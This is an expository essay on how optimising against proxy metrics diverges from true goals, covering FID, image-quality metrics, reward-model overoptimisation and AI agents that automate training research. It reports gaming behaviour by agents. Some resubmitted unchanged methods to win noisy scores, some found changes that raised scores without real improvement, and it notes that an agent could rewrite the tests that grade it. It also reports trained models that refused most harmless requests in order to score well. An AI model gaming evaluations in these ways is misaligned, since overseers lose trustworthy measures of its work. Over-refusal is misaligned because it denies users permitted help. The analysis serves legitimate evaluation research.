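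Testing FID on six families of damage is much better than testing it on one. Heusel and colleagues did not ask people to rate the damaged images, but it is safe to assume that more black rectangles make a portrait worse. However, all six families start with real photographs and damage them. A generator's first pictures look nothing like photographs, and its developer tries to lower their FID. The tests show that these kinds of damage raise FID, but not that every change that lowers FID improves the pictures.

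In the paper that introduced FID, Heusel and colleagues used it to help choose their generators' learning rates and decide when to stop training.

### Lowering FID without better images

By 2022, FID was the main metric for ranking image generators, although researchers had noticed that its rankings sometimes disagreed with people's. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated why. FID compares images using a network trained on ImageNet's classes. None of these is for people or faces, so the network has little need to record much about a face. The researchers calculated which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most. These were usually outside the face, in places where the network had detected something like a seat belt or a bow tie.

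This suggested that someone could lower FID just by choosing pictures with the right mix of seat belts and bow ties. To test this, the researchers used StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, without altering it or its pictures. They counted how many real faces the network put in each ImageNet class, then selected generated faces to match those counts. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

They then tried a stronger search, in which they generated 250,000 faces, gave each a weight, and used gradient descent to find the weights that minimised FID. When they drew 50,000 faces with these weights as probabilities, FID fell to 1.78, a reduction of 66 per cent. On collections of cats, cars, places and dogs, FID fell by 42 to 72 per cent.

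Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that a genuine 60 per cent improvement would be a major breakthrough and obvious to anyone looking at the pictures, but they could see no clear improvement. Faces with very high and very low weights included realistic and visibly defective ones in roughly equal proportions. The researchers also recalculated the distance using features from three other networks that were not used in the selection. The table gives the results for faces.

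| Network that supplies the features | What its training involved | Change after matching classes | Change after optimising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet classes | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Images without class labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The CLIP version barely moved. It is a held-out measure, meaning that the optimiser gets no feedback from it, but it is still a proxy, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the selected pictures may have been slightly better. The ResNet-50 result shows why a second metric needs to be chosen carefully. ResNet-50's training resembled Inception-v3's, so the ResNet-50 version showed more than half of a gain that people could hardly see.

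Training can also exploit FID by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator trained with feedback from a network that has already learned the ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at about the same FID and found many more distorted faces among its pictures. Human judges in an earlier study had also favoured StyleGAN2, which scored better on the CLIP version of FID too. Projected FastGAN's training probably taught it to reproduce whatever Inception-v3 detects.

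Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still regard FID as reliable for following a single training run, and usually for adjusting the settings of one generator. They doubt its use for comparing generators with different designs or training methods. This fits the earlier distinction between monitoring a system and searching for a new one. However, their evidence for FID's reliability in the first two uses is informal and comes partly from conversations with people who had trained thousands of generators.

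### Eleven image metrics as training objectives

Other image tasks, such as removing noise from a photograph, have an original with which a metric can compare the output. Researchers usually validate such metrics by checking how well their scores match people's ratings of images damaged by blur, noise, compression and so on. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) used the metrics as objectives and then asked people to judge the resulting images.

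Ding and colleagues first screened 17 metrics. For each one, they took either random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted it to improve its score against the original. The score always improved substantially, but with many metrics the final image looked worse than the starting one. They attribute this to metrics that discard information, since very different images can then score as identical. GMSD, for example, measures how unevenly errors are spread across an image, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

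The main experiment combined eleven metrics with four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging small ones and compressing large ones. Each of the 44 combinations had its own neural network. Every network first learned to minimise the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between pixel values, and then trained on its assigned metric. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric had the best average score on it, so the optimisation had worked. Then 25 people chose the better image in pairs of outputs from 20 test photographs.

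LPIPS and DISTS, which compare features from a neural network, produced the best results in sharpening, enlarging and compressing images. MAE and MS-SSIM, which compares local contrast and structure, worked best for removing noise.

These results look very different from the metrics' performance on ordinary benchmarks. The table's second column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 distorted images. The other columns give the average share of people's votes that agreed with the metric when it compared outputs from the trained networks, where guessing would score 0.50.

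| Metric | TID2013 | Removing noise | Sharpening | Enlarging | Compressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GMSD | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

VSI had the highest correlation on TID2013, but it did little better than guessing on the networks' outputs. LPIPS had one of the lowest correlations on TID2013 and was among the best on the outputs. DISTS did well on both, so benchmark agreement had some value, but a developer could not have used it to choose which of these metrics to optimise.

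One reason is that training produced kinds of damage that the standard collections don't contain. Networks trained on VSI, FSIM and GMSD added ripples around edges. These metrics rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so a network could match that while getting other things wrong. Training on MAD produced white dots, and training on VIF exaggerated contrast.

The experiment also includes clear cases where optimisation helped. Every network was first trained on MAE. On three tasks, further training on LPIPS or DISTS gave results that people preferred to those from MAE alone. On noise removal it did not, apparently because both metrics tolerate fine texture and the networks left some noise in place as if it were texture. So the task could determine whether optimisation improved the target, even with the same metric and training method.

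MS-SSIM is a milder example. It matches human ratings on the benchmarks far better than MAE, but people's judgements showed no significant difference between the networks trained on the two metrics in any of the four tasks.

This is unusually good evidence because people judged the final images. The test was small, though, with 20 photographs, and Ding and colleagues note that the kinds of damage depend on choices such as the network's design and starting point. They had also developed DISTS, but the judges didn't know the study's purpose, and LPIPS, which came from other researchers, did about as well on most tasks.

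### One reward model, two optimisers

The problem is harder for language models, because people have to read long answers to judge them. Finding out when optimisation against a reward model stops helping would mean asking people to judge new answers after every stage.

Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the target. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. This let them measure the proxy and the target together throughout the optimisation, which the tests of FID did not do.

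They used two optimisers. One was best-of-n selection, and the other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and differ between the two methods and between reward models. Under both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

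The following figures use invented constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| Distance, d | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

At a distance of 3, more selection would lower the target, while more reinforcement learning would still raise it, so a developer who found the best distance for one method could not use it for the other. Gao and colleagues found the same general pattern experimentally. Reinforcement learning required more divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also more to harm it.

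However, the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A developer who had recorded how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose under best-of-n would have had a reasonable guide to reinforcement learning. This is one of the more encouraging results on transfer between optimisers, but it covers only two, and both started from the same kind of model.

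Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods can also lead to over-optimisation. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the divergence. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

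None of these curves shows when human readers would have become less satisfied. A gold model always applies the same standard, unlike people, who disagree and make mistakes. It may also share weaknesses with proxies trained on its choices. If both score an answer too highly, the experiment will count it as a real improvement, so over-optimisation might begin earlier by human judgement than by the gold model's scores. GPT-4's judgements have a similar problem.

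### Accuracy and performance under optimisation

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Accuracy weights every pair equally, but the result of optimisation depends mostly on which answers get the highest scores.

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers to a question correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98 per cent, but anyone who picks the answer it ranks first gets the worst one. Another reward model could also get 99 pairs wrong, all among the worst fifty answers, and still rank the best answer first.

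Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, on data with different proportions of the preferences reversed. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a language model against the proxy and divided its gain in gold score by the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

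More accurate proxies generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to slightly understate the 0.75 correlation. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results, so a developer choosing between two good reward models may learn little from a small difference in accuracy.

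They also found that the most informative test depended on the optimiser. Accuracy was a better guide for best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, but for PPO when it compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimises harder, so the final answers tend to rank higher and mistakes near the top matter more.

The difference was especially large for mathematics questions. Accuracy on these questions had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on them, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Rewording the test questions without changing their meaning also weakened the correlation for PPO, but had less effect for best-of-n. A developer who validates a reward model with best-of-n because it takes little compute may therefore be using the wrong test for a model that will go through reinforcement learning.

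All ten reward models came from the same starting model and differed mainly in how many of their training preferences were reversed. Equally accurate reward models might vary more in how well they withstand optimisation if they came from different companies or were trained on different kinds of data. The experiment also depends on synthetic gold models, a limitation it shares with Gao and colleagues' experiment.

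### How much data does a search need?

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). It involves the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, M, and the divergence allowed during optimisation, K.

Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best item from a large collection. Each possible answer has an independent true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given question makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. On average, the expected gain in true quality can be no more than

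σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms correspond to two limits on the search. With a divergence of K, an optimiser can do roughly as well as someone who selects the best of e^K answers. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K exceeds log(2pM), further optimisation can't be expected to find better answers and may find worse ones.

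Under this formula, the number of comparisons needed rises quickly with the divergence. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7. Doubling that divergence would require about 1.8 billion comparisons and would raise the maximum gain by only 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, applied best-of-n with various values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score.

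If the theory is right, this peak should rise linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a line based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but one based on log M explained practically as much, at 99.0 per cent. Lines based on √M and M explained 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. The larger proxies gave somewhat better evidence for √(log M) over log M when the preferences contained no noise. The results are fairly convincing evidence that extra data bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

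The theory is pessimistic in assuming that each answer's quality is independent of every other's. Real reward models are useful because they can generalise from some answers to others. The experiment is more favourable than many real uses because the same unmodified language model produced the answers in both the training comparisons and the final test. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected from these answers but did not train a language model to write new ones. They leave such training, and human judges, to future work. More comparisons of the original model's answers might not help much if the trained model writes answers that the original almost never would.

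Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain such failures more generally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how AI models exploit flawed rewards. They argue that any score compresses complicated human preferences, so very different behaviour can earn the same score. A reward model may score a correct proof and a fabricated one equally, much as GMSD could not distinguish a perfect image from one with a uniform error. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, optimisation will favour it. This explanation is a hypothesis for organising a large literature rather than a tested law, but it fits the image experiments well.

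The survey also covers failures that don't appear in Gao and colleagues' curves. Some models exploit a reward model's simple biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. More capable models can learn a particular judge's weaknesses or interfere with the test itself. For instance, an AI agent that writes software may be able to rewrite the tests that grade it and get full marks without improving the program. A curve fitted to models that could only write answers would not predict this.

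## What happens when software searches over training methods?

An AI agent that designs training methods can change the data, the loss and the training program itself. This gives it more freedom than the optimisers in the image and reward-model experiments, which adjusted one model's internal numbers or chose among its answers. In 2026 several research groups gave agents this freedom and a score to raise, then measured the results another way. When the two measurements disagreed, the cause could be a kind of change that nobody had tested, luck in a finite test, or a different setting from the one used in the search.

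### Programs instead of settings

Conventional automated tuning chooses from a list of settings that a person has written down, such as how fast a model learns and how many layers it has. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, all variations on the same program. In AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model edits a training program instead of choosing from a list. It runs the edited program and keeps the edit if the score improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the edits can affect the architecture, the loss or any other part of the code.

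In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much agents gain from freedom to change the training method. They asked agents to make a small model less sycophantic, meaning less ready to abandon the truth to agree with a user. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's results and perfect results. Some agents could build any training data but had to use ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers. Their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Allowing one extra term in the loss raised this to 18.7 per cent, and lifting all limits on the training method raised it to 26.4 per cent. They ran each condition only once, but a search over data alone would apparently have missed most of the improvement.

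Agents may use only a small part of their freedom, though. In the unrestricted work on sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods followed the same 2023 paper in training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods from another experiment, on refusing disguised harmful requests, into eight families. By the second half of the runs, the methods were only as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 1.3 families. Starting five agents from five different human ideas made the methods more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. A developer could have guessed many of these families from published work, although nothing required the agents to stay within them.

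### A record score that did not transfer

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trains language models, meaning that it further trains models that have already learned from a large body of text. The system entered a 30-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One re-ran the baseline to measure how much results varied by chance, while the others could change aspects of training such as the data, the loss, the schedule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. Another agent then reviewed the evidence and wrote instructions for the next round.

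The system had its own internal score and could also see its results on the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | What the search did | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Started from a human-written method | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improved general training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combined earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Worked on the weakest kind of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
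| 4 | Looked for changes that would transfer | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the first two rounds, the internal score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04. A straight line through those results predicts a leaderboard score of about 0.91 when the internal score reaches 0.93. The actual score was 0.85. The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, where the internal score had long been stuck at about 0.65 and now reached as much as 0.82. Several candidates scored 0.93 to 0.94 overall on the internal measure but only 0.84 to 0.85 on the leaderboard.

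The system then gave equation puzzles less weight in training. Its internal score on them fell, but its leaderboard score did not. For the last round, the reviewing agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and instead asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score.

The most likely cause is that the third round targeted one kind of puzzle, whereas the early rounds had improved training in general. The rise in the internal score seems too large and consistent to be luck. A difference between the two tests may also have contributed. The system's remedies included rebalancing the kinds of puzzle, which would make sense if the internal test gave equation puzzles more weight than the leaderboard did. The early rounds would not have revealed such a difference if they improved all kinds of puzzle together.

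Shi and colleagues regard the reversal as evidence that an autonomous system can discover that its own measure has become misleading. This seems too generous, because people had already given the system permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as a warning. The system applied those rules well but did not have to invent them. An agent that saw only the internal score would have seen no sign of a problem.

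The system saw its leaderboard results after every round, so the leaderboard was not a held-out measure either. The system's final score of 0.86 was close to the best human entry's 0.87, but the last gain of 0.01 could be luck. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about the reversal rests on a single campaign that nobody has replicated.

### Coherent but unusable groups of books

A system that Chandran and colleagues ran at Amazon shows more simply how a new kind of change can break a proxy. It sorts millions of books into groups, divides those into smaller groups, and divides them again. The score, called weighted coherence, was

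0.5L₁ + 0.3L₂ + 0.2L₃,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarities between books in the same group at the three levels.

An agent found that it could raise the coherence score by increasing the number of codes available for labelling groups. More codes allow smaller groups, and the books in a small group tend to be more alike. But at the deeper levels the groups shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy unusable. The same design would probably get a high coherence score on a fresh set of books and be just as useless for browsing them, so neither luck nor a changed setting explains the failure.

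Chandran and colleagues limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. They wanted coherent groups of reasonable size that did not mix genres. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three targets at once. They concluded that the targets conflicted and that better tuning would not have solved the problem. The system's coherence eventually reached 2.1 times that of a version tuned by hand, but coherence alone does not measure whether the groups had become more useful.

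### Luck in a small test

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents improve programs that predict properties of molecules, such as how quickly the liver breaks down a drug. The study covered 36 tasks in three collections. To identify the source of any improvement, they let each agent change only one thing: the description of the molecules, the prediction model, or the training data, to which it could add measurements from outside sources.

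The agents received scores on validation molecules. After the search, for each kind of change, Ning and colleagues took the version with the best average validation score, retrained it, and scored it once on test molecules whose properties the agents had never seen. The table gives the average gain over a strong baseline, first on validation and then on test. A gain of 0.041 means an improvement of 4.1 per cent.

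| Collection | Description of molecules | Prediction model | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC, 22 tasks | 0.013, then 0.001 | 0.041, then 0.003 | 0.032, then 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet, 10 tasks | 0.020, then 0.010 | 0.018, then 0.023 | 0.001, then 0.001 |
| Polaris, 4 tasks | 0.028, then −0.014 | 0.066, then 0.042 | 0.022, then −0.019 |

The largest validation gain on TDC came from changes to the prediction model, but it almost vanished on the test molecules. Ning and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the agents made 100 attempts and the validation set was small. The explanation is plausible. If 100 versions were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.015, the best would appear about 0.038 better than it was. But the first version the search retained already had the gap between validation and test, when there had been less opportunity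 for lucky selection. Some lasting difference between the two sets of molecules may therefore have contributed.

The search still improved test performance. For each task, Ning and colleagues chose the kind of change with the largest validation gain, or kept the baseline if no gain was large enough. Average test gains were 0.013 on TDC, 0.011 on MoleculeNet and 0.042 on Polaris. The Polaris average covers only four tasks, but all four improved. A conventional tuner with the same number of attempts gained between 0.006 and 0.010 on those tasks, so the freedom to rewrite the code seems to have helped.

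Luck also inflates the winning scores in Chen and colleagues' study, as they acknowledge, because each winning method was the best of roughly 150. They classified 2.4 per cent of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. None of these methods became the reported winner. Because scores are noisy, an agent that has run out of real improvements can still get a higher score by resubmitting, so a long search may end in a series of almost identical submissions.

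### A changed setting

The Polaris result for outside data needs a different explanation, because the added measurements made predictions on the test molecules worse than the baseline's. Ning and colleagues think the measurements came from laboratory tests that did not match those behind the Polaris data. A filter ruled out leaked answers as the cause by removing test molecules and their close relatives, and by rejecting three entire databases that contained 64 to 89 per cent of the test molecules for a task. On TDC, adding outside data produced the best test gain of any single kind of change, so it is not harmful in itself.

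*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) studied a much narrower search under changed conditions. It compared neural networks in pools of 48, which differed in five settings, including learning rate and size. The networks predicted properties of molecules and proteins and the effects of drugs, and the researchers then used them on data that often differed from the training data. On the molecular tasks, networks that did well in validation usually also did well in use, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.77. On a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, the correlation was −0.10. Every protein variant in the data used after training worked better than any variant in the training data, so validation on the familiar range could not show which network would predict best beyond it.

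Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped that a property of the trained network itself could replace validation in such cases. They used the average squared size of its activations, which they expected to be smaller in networks that generalise well. This signal did correlate with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error in use and its error on training data, on most tasks. But the best network is the one with the lowest error in use, and

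error in use = training error + generalisation gap.

Suppose one network has a training error of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, while another has a training error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3. The first network's error in use is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4, so a search for the smallest gap would choose the worse network even if it measured the gap perfectly.

On Hydrophobic Core, the correlation between signal and gap was −0.30 after the researchers controlled for the networks' design and learning rate, compared with 0.16 to 0.35 on the molecular tasks. Combining the signal with validation made selection significantly worse on this task, where validation was weakest. The changed setting had weakened validation and also reversed the correlation that was supposed to replace it.

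On another protein task, Amylase, the signal favoured networks that had collapsed, even though choosing by it seemed to beat validation in all 20 repetitions. In a typical collapsed network, 99.8 per cent of the internal units were permanently inactive, and the predictions were nearly the same for every protein. Inactive units have activations of zero, so a network that had learned almost nothing got an excellent score on the signal.

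The collapsed networks also had low squared error, because the task was so hard that predicting the training average for every protein beat almost every working network. But they could not rank proteins, so they were useless for finding the best ones, and squared error was a poor proxy too. Once the researchers excluded networks with more than half their units inactive, the signal's advantage was no longer significant. A search over five ordinary settings was enough to reach networks for which both the signal and squared error failed.

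### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, reports a search in which the best method worked much better in some new settings than in others. The researchers trained a stronger language model on the answers of a weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI models more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

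(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher).

A score of 0 means the strong model performs no better than its teacher, while 1 means it does as well as it could have with correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

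The agents had developed their methods on conversational tasks. When the researchers tried the best method on new kinds of task, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

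The most natural explanation for the uneven transfer is that the setting changed. Anthropic suggests that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with, and recommends letting them test on several kinds of task during the search. The production result is weaker evidence, because the trial tested only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a small real benefit could have gone unnoticed.

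Some agents also found new kinds of change that raised the score without making the strong model learn better from its teacher. The researchers noticed and disqualified these results, which would have counted as successes on score alone.

### Several benchmarks at once

Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents spent up to 48 hours designing methods to train a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. Each method's score was the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of its results on three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't score well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring another. If a method closes the whole gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 67 per cent and the geometric mean is zero.

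The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before admitting it. They checked that the answers marked correct were right and that the questions brought out the intended behaviour rather than confusion about the task. Each benchmark also had to run within about 30 minutes and differ from the others in subject, scoring, question source or form of interaction. They chose models with starting scores between 0.05 and 0.9, because a model near the top has little room to improve and one near zero may be unable to do the task. These checks covered the untrained models' responses, but could not show what would happen to the benchmark under every training method the agents might invent.

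The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96 per cent (for exploiting flawed measures of success). On a benchmark the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Improvements also appeared in larger models and in nearly all of the audits, in which another AI model invented new conversations to provoke the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues chose each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism on different material. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, so their deception test would not show whether a method that reduces one also reduces the other. The unseen benchmark for power seeking consisted of new games from a collection the agents had already used. The results are good evidence that the methods transfer to new material, but weaker evidence that they transfer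 to related behaviours with other causes.

### Removing the variety

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by having a team optimise only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but the figures on two others from the usual set were −11.9 and 2.0 per cent. The agents in the main experiment had optimised all three and reached a geometric mean of 79 per cent, so they must have closed at least 49 per cent of the gap on each.

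However, the method from the single benchmark also closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on the unseen benchmark from the main experiment. Someone who tested it only there would have thought it worked generally. The unseen benchmark is therefore less convincing evidence of broad improvement, at least for prompt injection.

A larger experiment on disguised harmful requests gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3, 24.2 or 79.2 per cent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that had not been used to develop it, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

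A model can score well on these benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless ones. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1 and 95.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 and 43.1 per cent for the accepted ones. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. That model resembles the hypothetical one that contradicts every claim, and the cause is again a new kind of change. The researchers caught the problem because they had anticipated excessive refusal and checked for it.

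Another check, which rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, was less sensitive. Chen and colleagues measured general ability with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The winning methods for all ten behaviours lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they still passed because the tests were so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear damage. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way, even though some of the experiments started from the same model and so were not fully independent.

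Higher benchmark scores also stopped predicting much better behaviour in the audits. The table shows audit scores, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), for methods at different benchmark ranks.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at about the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
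| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods were hardly better than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, that the small models or short training may have limited further progress, or that progress may have continued too slowly to detect. Four methods for each behaviour are too few to tell these explanations apart.

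Chen and colleagues also tried a search on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap in an audit covering all ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had used that audit to score the sets throughout the search, so some of the 65 per cent may be due to luck or to behaviour that the model shows only in that audit.

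## Can the search be kept where the proxy has been tested?

A developer who can't test the proxy on everything an optimiser might try can confine the optimiser to what the tests covered. The simplest way is to search only over the dose within the tested family. In the hypothetical example, the developer would train models with between 0 and 40 per cent corrective examples and keep the one with the best proxy score. A model could still score well by chance, but this search can't find the model that contradicts everyone.

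Keeping the search where the proxy has been tested also limits what it can find. The best of the tested models has a review score of 92, and even a perfect benchmark score would raise that only to 96. Cardiologists who followed this rule would have adjusted statin doses and never prescribed PCSK9 inhibitors. Chen and colleagues' agents made much less progress on sycophancy when they could change only the training data, and a search that varied only the amount of one kind of data would presumably have done even worse.

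A compromise is to let the optimiser make other changes but penalise it for moving away from familiar behaviour. The right penalty depends on how closely the proxy follows the target.

### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies agents that follow a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The paper starts with a reference policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A score is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the target across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Such a proxy can still be very wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

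They measure distance from the reference policy with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = Σ [new(y) − old(y)]² / old(y),

where old(y) and new(y) are the shares of the time that the reference policy and the new policy spend on each combination y of situation and action. If the old policy chooses equally between two replies and the new one always gives the first, χ² is 1. It grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. In the earlier example of a buggy reply that went from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence was only 0.006, but χ² is about 1.

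Let G_P and G_V be the average gains in proxy and target, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_V ≥ (1/r) [G_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To see why, rescale proxy and target so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let D be the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled target. Under the reference policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its mean is G_P − rG_V, which equals Σ [new(y) − old(y)] D(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most

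√(Σ old(y) D(y)²) × √(Σ [new(y) − old(y)]² / old(y)) = √((1 − r²)χ²).

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the bound guarantees a target gain of at least 0.125 when χ² is 2.25, but allows a loss of up to 0.25 when χ² is 4. Whether a proxy gain guarantees a target gain therefore depends on how far the policy moved to get it.

The guarantee is very conservative. In the earlier best-of-n example with normal errors, r is about 0.71. When each answer is improbable, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which gives the following results.

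| Samples | χ² | Actual target gain | Guaranteed target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 1.25 | −0.20 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 2.29 | −17.8 |

Selection helps throughout, but the guarantee has to cover every target with the same correlation, including those whose errors are far from normally distributed. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the bound sometimes can't rise above zero even though a better policy exists. Maximising it then prevents harm but may bring no benefit.

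The developer also has to estimate r, which is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose the scorer is exact except on the buggy reply, and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The true correlation is about 0.1, and the bound correctly does not guarantee any gain from the new model. But 99 in 100 samples of 10,000 replies would not include the buggy one. From such a sample, the developer would estimate a correlation of 1, and the formula would give a guaranteed gain of ten standard deviations.

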